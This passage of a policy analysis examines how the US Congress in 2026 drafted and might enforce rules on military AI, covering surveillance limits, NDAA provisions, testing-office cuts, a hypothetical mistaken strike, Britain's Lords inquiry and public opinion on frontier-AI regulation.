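- use AI to infer a person's religion, race, immigration status or political identity;
- use AI to obtain Americans' personal data from brokers for payment.

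The first of these is close to the warrant rule that most Americans seem to want. It would also close much of the gap left by "any lawful use", because buying location records lawfully would no longer be enough to let AI search them. The last restricts only the use of AI to obtain the data, so an analyst might still buy the same file without AI, although the other clauses would limit what AI could then do with it.

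The ban on inferring a person's politics or religion, by contrast, is too broad. It covers "an individual", not just Americans, and applies to intelligence analysis. Read literally, it would stop an analyst from using AI to work out which faction a foreign general supports. That gives the Pentagon a good objection to a clause that might otherwise be popular.

These limits would bind only the Defense Department. The department includes the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had searched purchased location data, but not the FBI, the CIA or ICE. For those agencies the more important debate was over Section 702, which allows the warrantless collection of foreigners' communications. Congress renewed it for only two years in 2024, so the debate returned as the 20 April 2026 expiry date approached. Reformers wanted to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages,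 and some also wanted to stop agencies from buying personal data without a court order.

The last renewal, when the House tied 212–212 on the warrant requirement, showed that neither party was united on it:

| House vote on a warrant for searching Americans' messages, April 2024 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 128 | 86 |
| Democrats | 84 | 126 |

Within a week, the House also voted 219–199 for a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Members of both parties supported it, but the Senate never voted on it.

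A Democrat was president at the time, and 60% of the Republicans who voted supported the warrant rule, compared with 40% of the Democrats. If members mainly trust a president of their own party, Democratic support should have been higher and Republican support lower under Trump. The party breakdown of any 2026 House votes on a warrant rule would test this. Voters' views of NSA surveillance shifted in a similar way when the White House changed parties. A majority of each party could therefore support a warrant rule at some point without both doing so at the same time.

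### How the drafts compare with what people wanted

The public's clearest demands did not produce the strongest clauses:

| Position in the polls | Closest text | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An operator must approve lethal force (73%, Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Senate committee: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Draft, and weaker than the demand |
| A treaty should ban lethal autonomous weapons (74%, University of Maryland) | No ban in the Senate committee's framework | The committee urged greater use |
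| AI monitoring without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment (70%, ITIF) | HALO Act: no AI tracking of people in the US without a court order or similar authority | The Senate committee chose less specific protections |
| The military should not use AI to select targets (51%, Quinnipiac) | House committee: guidelines for AI that recommends targets | Draft, and it regulates the practice instead of ending it |
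| AI companies should be able to restrict military use (44%, YouGov) | Nothing comparable in the Senate committee's framework | Still in dispute in the courts |

The table omits the strictest clause in the Senate text, a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, because few of the polls asked about it. The clause was probably easy to accept, since no prominent faction in Washington wants a machine to make that decision.

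### What explains these clauses?

Much of the Senate text predates the dispute. The phrase about human judgment and the review by senior officials both date from the first version of the directive, in 2012. The nuclear ban dates from 2023, when Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed one. In the NDAA for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In January 2026, a reader who knew only these documents could have predicted perhaps half the framework.

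The newer parts are the incident repository, the more detailed list of controls and records, the House plan for targeting software and the attempt to write the whole framework into law. Hegseth's January order may have prompted the last of these, because it gave legislators a reason to put the department's earlier restraints into statute before a secretary could drop them. They would have had that reason even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's contract.

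The Iran war best explains the House plan. Clark linked the plan directly to the military's use of AI to plan strikes in Iran, and the committee debated the war while it wrote the bill. Anthropic's case gave the House less reason to regulate software that recommends targets to an officer, because neither of the company's two limits covered it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes wider friction between Congress and the Pentagon over the war and over firings of senior officers that some lawmakers considered political. Field sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Some AI rules may come more from this conflict than from voters' views of AI.

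The dispute with Anthropic most clearly influenced the Democrats' separate bills. Schiff's bill combines limits on autonomous weapons with limits on domestic surveillance, both of which Anthropic defended. But the committee kept much more of the weapons limits than of the surveillance limits, and the Senate framework does not appear to give suppliers any right to set conditions. The Senate bill does include sections on competition in buying AI and on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform. These fit the department's conclusion from the dispute that it should not have relied on one model.

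The minority party's incentives explain why so many of the bills came from Democrats. A minority senator cannot schedule a vote but can easily introduce a bill and use it to criticise the administration. Party strategy explains less about the Senate committee, whose Republicans could have rejected the text by Coons and Reed and left the subject to the Pentagon. They probably accepted it because it kept the Pentagon's own standard and encouraged more use of the weapons, so it did not require them to side with Anthropic.

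Public opinion is the weakest explanation for the details of what the committee wrote. Large majorities of both parties support the warrant rule, but the committee was least specific on that rule. It was most willing to legislate where the Pentagon already had a similar policy. Public opinion may still have made it safe for Republicans to support some rules and kept the subject in the news, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the war, which began within days of the dispute.

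I think the dispute and the war affected when Congress acted more than what it wrote. Congress had required reports for years before 2026, which suggests that members were already moving slowly towards rules of some kind. Prescribing how weapons must work was still a large step beyond asking for reports, and it came in the first NDAA drafts after February.

### What the November elections change

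Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, and Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried the result would slow data centre construction. The new Congress will not meet until 3 January 2027. Until then, the outgoing Congress, which has Republican majorities in both chambers, can still finish the NDAA. If it doesn't, both versions lapse and the new Congress must start again. Recent NDAAs have become law in the second half of December, so the lack of a compromise early in the month was not unusual.

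Even the old majority normally needs Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, so Democrats have some power to protect the Coons–Reed language. They could also hold out for stronger limits on surveillance, but that would risk the rest of the bill, including military pay, over clauses the Senate committee has already declined to adopt.

The biggest change from January will be who can investigate. Democrats will choose the committee chairs in any chamber they control, and chairs decide on hearings and can usually issue subpoenas. A chair can demand documents on matters the minority could only ask the Pentagon about, such as how Maven chose targets in Iran or whether Hegseth had considered milder measures against Anthropic. In 1975 and 2015, the party opposing the president also controlled the chambers that forced changes in surveillance.

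New laws will be harder to pass. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would still need many Republican votes. Their first full chance to draft the rules themselves will be the NDAA for fiscal 2028, which the committees would normally begin writing in the spring of 2027.

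## Can Congress check how the military uses AI?

Even if every AI clause in the defence bill became law, Congress would still have to check whether the Pentagon was obeying them. Members need information about how the armed forces use AI, experts who can interpret it, the authority to demand changes, and the will to use that authority. Public distrust of the Pentagon affects each of these needs differently.

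### Information

Nobody outside the government knows how much the military spends on AI. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from a legal institute that favours tighter limits, puts the total since 2016 at $75 billion or more. That figure leaves out secret programmes and those where the extent of AI use is unclear. The defence committees can see classified budgets, but few of their staff may read the most secret parts, and members cannot repeat in public what they learn there.

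Contract terms are also hard to see. Anthropic's limits became public because the company and the Pentagon fell out and then argued in court. Google and xAI have had no such dispute with the Pentagon, so outsiders know less about their terms.

Congress has also cut off some information itself. When the Pentagon has few ways to compare prices, the law can require a contractor to certify its costs. The fiscal 2026 defence act raised the threshold for this requirement from $2 million to $10 million (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*). It also exempted "nontraditional" contractors, a category that includes many technology firms.

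Even with full access to the files, Congress might not be able to explain a model's output. Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army, so the Army depends on a supplier to explain the targeting software it uses. In another case Toh describes, the Army's chief technology officer called a battlefield communications system from Anduril, Palantir and others a "black box" because the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army says it has since reduced the problem, but before that its own experts could not have told a congressional committee who had access to what.

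When the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09 for a weapon, its notice to the defence committees must now include the reason for the waiver and its duration. This requirement doesn't cover programs like Maven.

Public distrust helps Congress check military AI mainly by making employees, reporters and campaigners look harder for problems. It helps less with strikes abroad than with surveillance at home, because the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described depends on people who can complain to a member of Congress, and people living near a target in Iran have no representative there. Distrust can also leave Congress with less information, since officials who expect a hostile hearing have a reason to classify records or not create them.

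### Expertise

The Congressional Research Service explains law and policy to members of Congress but does not test software. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on technical questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Congress relies heavily on an office inside the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for evidence on whether weapons work.

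In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to drop functions the law did not require and to cut its staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also gave contracting officers seven days to end the office's contractor support. Civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

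*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and that some were overseeing kinds of weapons they did not know well. For about two months, the staff had trouble getting test data because the department had stopped work on a support contract. They also had less secure space for classified work.

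The office had 173 weapon programmes to oversee in 2025, almost six for each remaining civilian post. Some of those posts are administrative, but the office also has military staff.

In February 2026 the office was also overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of these programmes.

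The proposed two-thirds budget cut would come on top of these losses. The Senate committee would give the office testing duties that apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway", including to the fast-track programmes it now mostly does not watch. The committee's text also lets the director delegate these duties to a "designee", which the Coons–Reed bill does not. A director with thirty civilians on staff would be tempted to delegate them to the service that is buying the weapon.

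GAO can investigate the Pentagon but cannot make it act. In one review of weapons testing, GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

The shortage extends well beyond Congress. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. Its foreword, co-written by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, reports agreement that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. But Shanahan also criticizes early Pentagon efforts in which he took part, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as an outsider's complaint.

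Public distrust does little to build the government's expertise in AI. Voters of both parties like the idea of having the government test AI, but if Hetherington is right, those who distrust the government may not want to pay for the testers. Members of an unpopular Congress also have little to gain from spending more on their own staff.

### Authority

A committee can enforce a rule only if it can recognise a breach, which is difficult when the rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Suppose a chair asks a general whether twenty seconds was enough to review a target. The general can answer that it was appropriate given the pace of operations, and nothing in the rule's wording contradicts that.

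The U.S. Senate committee's text defines the levels by how much risk a weapon's failure would pose to human life. The risk is little or none at Level 1 and moderate to high at Level 2. The levels determine how much testing a weapon needs, but not what an officer must do before it fires.

The requirement that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A drone designed without a radio link might therefore meet the requirement even though nobody can recall it.

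The Coons–Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), was loosened in committee. The original bill would have made "continuous and rigorous human oversight" official policy, and the committee changed this to "appropriate human oversight". The original also required a warrant for using AI to track people in the United States. The committee removed the warrant requirement and kept a ban on tracking that the Constitution does not otherwise permit, with an exception for activities that follow the law, so the ban mostly covers tracking that is already illegal.

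The committee also dropped a procedure for weapons without continuous human monitoring. The secretary could have exempted such a weapon from the new rules after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, but only if no defence committee objected within 30 days. The procedure would have given Congress its most direct say over individual weapons, but it was legally doubtful because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress generally cannot block executive decisions without passing a law.

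Another weakness is that the committee's text requires weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon could change part of its own legal duty by rewriting an internal order. On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

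A House bill introduced in July shows what a more enforceable rule might look like. Sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett, it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source during a five-year period, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A committee could ask whether a target had been verified this way and expect a yes-or-no answer.

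The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) accepts a second source "not exclusively generated" by AI, so a report partly written by AI might qualify.

Public distrust of military AI could add most to Congress's authority, because most Americans want an operator to approve lethal force, and that rule is specific enough for a committee to enforce.

### Will

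Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the Senate committee's rules to the Anthropic dispute and described them as the committee's first attempt at this kind of regulation. Public attention can evidently get members to start, but persisting is harder because so few votes in Congress are about military AI alone. The committee sent its defence bill to the Senate by 18 to 9, and Senator Mark Kelly voted against it even though it contained AI provisions he had sought. He objected to the $1.15 trillion price, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A voter could not tell from that vote where Kelly stood on autonomous weapons.

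Party loyalty weakens oversight when one party holds both the White House and Congress, because an investigation embarrasses the majority's president. Distrust that follows party lines makes this worse, because it gives the opposition a reason to investigate and the president's party a reason to call the investigation an attack.

The defence industry gives members of both parties another reason for caution. Palantir and Anduril, which makes AI-powered drones, each earned a record of more than $900 million in defence revenue in 2025. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026. Factories and contracts create constituents who want the purchases to continue, while a testing office has no comparable group of supporters.

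AI companies and investors also fund election campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded a rival group. The two groups are mostly fighting over rules for commercial AI, so a member of Congress who asks how Maven picks targets can expect little money or blame from either, and few votes from the public. Public distrust makes members more willing to act while a scandal is in the news, but a careful inquiry can easily last longer than the news coverage, and even longer than the two-year term of the representative who began it.

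### A hypothetical strike on the wrong building

The following case is invented. During an air campaign, a program similar to Maven combines satellite images with intercepted phone signals and recommends striking a weapons store. It has mistakenly matched the signals to the workshop next door. A captain with 300 recommendations to review that day approves this one after forty seconds. The missile hits where the captain aimed it and kills nine workers.

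| | Current policy | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| What record would exist? | Ordinary strike records, but the directive requires no log of the software's advice | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions, if the rules cover this program |
| Who would see it? | The command and its investigators | The same people, plus the staff of a Pentagon incident repository |
| When would a committee learn of the strike? | Within 48 hours if it counts as a "sensitive military operation", otherwise whenever someone tells them | Within 48 hours, with more detail after seven days |
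| When would it learn that AI chose the building? | Possibly never | Possibly never, unless a member asks |

Under current policy, the chain fails at the first step. The program is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply. Investigators would probably have the captain's approval and video of the strike, but they might not know which version of the model was used, what evidence was on the screen or how long the captain spent on it. The Pentagon has had an instruction on civilian harm since December 2023, but the Brennan Center says the department has closed most of its civilian protection efforts. The officers who assess the deaths might reasonably conclude that the intelligence was bad and never mention the software.

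The Senate text improves on this, but its record-keeping rules might not cover the program. They apply to AI that supports "the validation of a target", the check that a possible target meets the legal criteria. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the software only proposed the building and the captain validated it. The program could also fall under an exception for "systems that are not weapon systems", although that exception appears in a list of autonomous weapons and may not apply to other software. CSIS argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, which would remove the doubt about the exception.

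If the rules did apply, a reviewer could see the forty seconds. Another section would make decisions to use force attributable to human commanders, so the reviewer would probably name the captain, but might say less about whoever decided that one captain could check 300 targets in a day.

The committees would learn of the strike under a separate part of the bill, which expands an existing duty to report sensitive operations. The 48-hour notice would give the location, the intended target, the estimate of civilians present and any sign of civilian casualties. The seven-day notice would add the criteria for the strike and the intelligence behind it. Neither list mentions AI. The incident repository would record that the software had picked the wrong target, but the bill directs the Pentagon to share the repository's findings within the department, not with Congress. The department's annual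 report to the defence committees on how it administers the section could give the number of incidents without describing any of them.

So one set of officials would tell Congress about the workshop, another would know about the software, and nobody would have to connect the two. Adding a line to the seven-day notice that states whether AI recommended the target and how long a person reviewed it would close much of that gap.

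The volume of notices would still be a problem, because the seven-day notice must describe each engagement and the military reportedly struck as many as 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. Committee staff reading a thousand descriptions would be in much the same position as the captain.

The bill would also inform Congress through suppliers. The largest AI contractors would have to report acute national security risks, including worrying behaviour by their models, within 72 hours, and the Pentagon would pass the reports to the armed services committees within seven days. But a supplier that cannot see what the military asks its model, as Anthropic could not, would probably learn of the workshop from news reports.

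The department could also cite a clause near the end of the AI section. The clause says the section does not prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of AI in a crisis, conflict or war, which is when this strike would happen.

### Does oversight slow useful systems or drive them into secrecy?

Hegseth argued that the test office slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. Former defence officials thought that cutting it could speed up fielding but sacrifice an independent check, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Speed matters because an enemy that changes its jamming every week can make a drone useless before testers finish their report, and soldiers may die waiting for a better-tested one.

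Much of the delay has causes other than testing. In its latest annual review of weapons programmes, GAO found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver quickly despite using the fast track more, and that some fast-track programmes began with immature technology. But GAO's review of the test office also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, so testing does add some delay.

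To save time, the Senate text would make each approval last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant" of the system. But a retrained model can look like a minor variant on paper and still make different mistakes.

Some evidence supports the worry about secrecy. Staff of the test office told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests, and parts of Total Information Awareness survived through a classified annex. A rule that covers only one type of programme gives officials a reason to label a programme as something else. Congress can reduce that incentive by basing the rule on what a system does, as the committee's testing clause does. GAO also asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the test office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes. Cleared committee members could then see the test results while the programmes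 stayed secret from the public.

Incident reports are harder for Congress to oversee, because officers may not file them if they expect a senator to read them. The committee modelled its repository on aviation safety reporting, which works partly because pilots can admit mistakes without much fear of punishment. Congress could let the Pentagon keep reports of near misses, receive anonymised statistics about them, and require full reports only when people die. Legislators would miss some warnings, but those warnings might otherwise go unreported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that the House bill also includes an AI incident programme, so negotiators have a reason to keep some version of the repository.

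### The British inquiry

Britain has no equivalent of the yearly defence policy bill, and its parliament has less control over military programmes than Congress does. In 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, set up a special committee on AI in weapon systems, which published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The committee treated public confidence and democratic endorsement as conditions the government had to meet in developing and using such weapons. It wanted a larger role for Parliament and an official working definition of autonomous weapons.

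The government replied in February 2024. It shared many of the committee's aims and repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But it declined to adopt a definition of them and argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient. Parliament therefore has trouble checking the promise, because the Ministry of Defence can decide what "fully autonomous" means. The ministry published its own rules on dependable AI later that year. Like Directive 3000.09, they are internal policy, which the ministry can revise without a vote.

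Unlike Congress, the Lords committee had most of a year for one subject, evidence from many experts, and members who never face an election. But it could not attach conditions to the defence budget, and it ended once it reported, so it could not press the ministry for years as the Senate's permanent intelligence committee can press agencies. Congress has far stronger powers, though its members depend on parties, donors and voters.

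Making public confidence a condition would also have raised the question of how to measure it. Polls are one option. In the nine-country survey, only Britons gave the autonomous defence system an average rating below the midpoint, so by the Lords committee's standard, a British government would still have had to win people over before fielding such a system.

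## Does distrust of military AI help or hinder general rules for frontier AI?

General rules for frontier AI would govern how companies build, test and release their most capable models, whoever the customer is. People who distrust the Pentagon's use of AI might want stricter rules for every AI company, or they might doubt that the same government should write and enforce those rules. In either case, distrust of one use of AI would change the law on others. Opposition to AI targeting and demand for general regulation both grew between 2025 and October 2026, but there is little evidence that one caused the other.

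### Where general rules stood in December 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, though members of both parties had proposed several. The most detailed is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. It would require large developers to undergo safety audits by outside firms twice a year, according to Sludge (2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

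Two Senate bills focus on testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. Their bill comes closest to licensing, because companies could not release an advanced system without joining the programme. Hawley called it "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to test frontier models before release and set up voluntary reporting of safety incidents, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

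States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets similar duties from January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a company to get permission before it releases a model.

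AI companies and the Trump administration object to a patchwork of state laws. Congress has so far refused to override those laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to withhold some federal funds, according to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. The Obernolte–Trahan draft reopened the dispute. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had instead proposed that federal law adopt recent and pending state rules, in a blueprint that Khan (2026) analysed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

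The White House has relied on voluntary agreements. An executive order of 2 June called on the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on AI security, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by August the administration had finished a framework for reviewing frontier models but would not disclose its contents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already read a draft and suggested edits. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, asked Trump to publish the framework because it gave the government priority access to frontier models through a confidential process.

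On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the dates in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

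| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

The auditors have no binding deadline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms partly as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

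### What the public wants from general rules

Most registered voters want more regulation than this. Reuters and Ipsos polled them just after the signing, from 30 September to 5 October (Ipsos, *Latest U.S. opinion polls*, 2026). The poll found that 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Stricter regulation was supported by 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans (International Business Times, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026). Criticism of the administration was only partly partisan, since a third of Republicans shared it.

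Other October polls had similar results. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was nearly as high, at 62%, among people who use AI often. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

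People agree less about who should be in charge. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% chose the government and 37% chose the companies themselves, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Respondents could evidently pick more than one. The survey also found that 54% wanted the government to write the rules and 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules, but only 16% would let each company write its own.

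Most people seem happy for the government to require tests but would rather someone else ran them. When Navigator Research asked people which three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% named independent experts, the top choice, and 33% named a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. Even so, a July survey found strong support in both parties for an AI agency and a government-designed test, according to Baeza Garcia's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (2026).

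Opinion is divided when a poll doesn't offer independent experts as an answer. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A federal law that overrides state AI laws would therefore take power from a level of government that voters trust about as much as Congress.

### Has it brought attention, allies or demand for testers?

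Distrust of military AI could help general rules by getting people to care about AI. The Pentagon–Anthropic dispute and the Iran war made frontier models national news in the spring, but Navigator Research's figures suggest that this did little to make AI a priority. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By August, six months after the dispute became public, the figure was 11%. It then rose to 16% in September and 21% in October. Attention may have risen in the spring and fallen before August, but in that case the dispute's effect did not last.

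The autumn jump probably had other causes. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, attributes public worry to malfunctioning AI agents, break-ins at companies' systems, warnings of human extinction and data centres' electricity use. In the poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, so worry about jobs was much more common than worry about war.

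The same poll does contain evidence of growing distrust of military AI, with opposition to the government using AI to decide on military targets rising from 49% in August 2025 to 57%. A general loss of confidence in AI could explain both this rise and the demand for regulation. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues linked support for military AI to optimism about AI in general, but could not show which came first. To find out whether worries about military AI affect views on regulation, a pollster would have to give a report about AI targeting to a random subset of respondents, then ask all respondents about rules for commercial models.

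The link is more visible among legislators. Four of the senators who wrote military AI bills in the spring, Gillibrand, Coons, Kelly and Schiff, joined Warner in an August letter about frontier AI in general. Fortune reported that the senators pressed the administration to explain its "unpredictable approach" to overseeing these models. Work on military AI may well have given them the staff knowledge and the grievances to take on the wider subject. But senators who already cared about AI would naturally work on both. All five are Democrats, so the letter does not show a cross-party coalition forming.

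Majorities of both parties' voters already want general rules for AI, so they don't need the issue of military AI to unite them. Adding the military could even make agreement harder. In YouGov's July survey, the parties were 12 points apart on whether AI was advancing too quickly, but 54 points apart on a large increase in the defence budget. Campaigners could avoid some of this division by talking about human control, on which the parties agree, instead of the Pentagon. I have found no case of a Republican legislator backing a general AI bill because of concern about military uses of AI, so the claim that distrust builds a cross-party coalition remains unproven.

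Congress's committee structure also makes it harder for a coalition on military AI to carry over to commercial AI. Armed services committees write the defence bill, while a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee oversees commercial AI. Representatives who have learned to negotiate about targeting software may have no seat on the committee that handles audits of OpenAI. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) suggests that those who did have a say had other concerns, as Republicans were disagreeing over children's safety online, copyright and data centres a month after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

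Demand for independent testers seems to be the strongest link between distrust of military AI and public support for oversight of frontier AI. When ITIF asked people whom they trusted on AI decisions, they chose a review board over the military and the companies, and they also choose outside experts to test commercial models. But Gallup recorded 72% support for independent testing in 2025, before the dispute, so distrust of the Pentagon's behaviour in 2026 cannot have created that demand, though it might help to sustain it.

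The accord meets that demand only in part. Each company will hire its own auditor, as public companies do for their accounts. An auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason not to be too harsh. A vast majority of Americans would go further and require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

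The most direct spillover would come through Pentagon purchasing. The Senate committee's defence bill would require 72-hour reports from AI contractors, and because civilian customers often use models closely related to military ones, those reports could reveal dangers well outside the armed forces. But unless Congress also sent the reports to a civilian regulator, a hospital using a similar model might never hear about a fault that a defence committee had known about for months.

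### Does distrust of the military turn people against a regulator?

People who distrust the security agencies may not want them to test commercial AI, but the administration has given these agencies a prominent part in its plans. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the December deadlines, according to Stan. One vice chair is Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic's limits. Civilian officials also take part, including Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. Emil Michael's two roles are still awkward for Anthropic, which must discuss safety controls with an official who has called some of its restrictions a danger to military operations.

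There are good reasons to involve security agencies. Only people with access to secrets can judge whether a model gives away useful details of nuclear weapons design, for example, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic on that problem. But an agency that also wants to use a model has a stake in what the tests count as a fault. A civil-liberties group might see a refusal to analyse Americans' phone records as a safety feature, while an intelligence agency might see it as unreliability. If the tests were secret, outsiders would find it hard to tell which view had prevailed.

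Polls give this worry some support. Only 26% trusted the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them, and many more people want AI tested by independent experts than by the government. Hetherington's work on trust suggests that people who distrust the government would also be less willing to pay for a federal regulator. But a majority in Gallup's survey wanted the government to write the rules, and the July survey found strong support for an agency. Distrust appears to affect which regulator people prefer much more than whether they want one.

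None of these polls asked about tests run by intelligence agencies. A survey experiment could describe the same testing programme to everyone and vary only the organisation running it, for example the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency or an independent laboratory. Until somebody runs such an experiment, it is plausible but unproven that a prominent role for security agencies would reduce public support for a testing law.

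### Has Anthropic's part in the dispute made safety partisan?

General rules could also suffer if Republican voters came to see AI safety as the cause of a single company, Anthropic, which their president has attacked. Most Republicans sided with Hegseth in March, and since February Anthropic has been funding support for candidates who favour regulation. A Republican legislator who supports a testing bill might therefore be accused of acting for Anthropic.

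Republican voters do not seem to have drawn that conclusion. Seven months after the dispute, 61% of them supported stricter rules in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Navigator Research found the same percentage wanting more regulation. Navigator Research also found that support among all Americans had risen six points since December 2025, which makes a collapse among Republicans unlikely. The administration that had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk accepted the company's signature on the September accord.

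Politicians sounded more divided than voters. In Politico's *Trump's partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (April 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, complained that the debate over AI regulation had "become rapidly partisan" and was considering stepping back from it. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, blamed House Republican leaders for ending a bipartisan AI task force and leaving the subject largely to the White House. Neither lawmaker's account of the division involves Anthropic.

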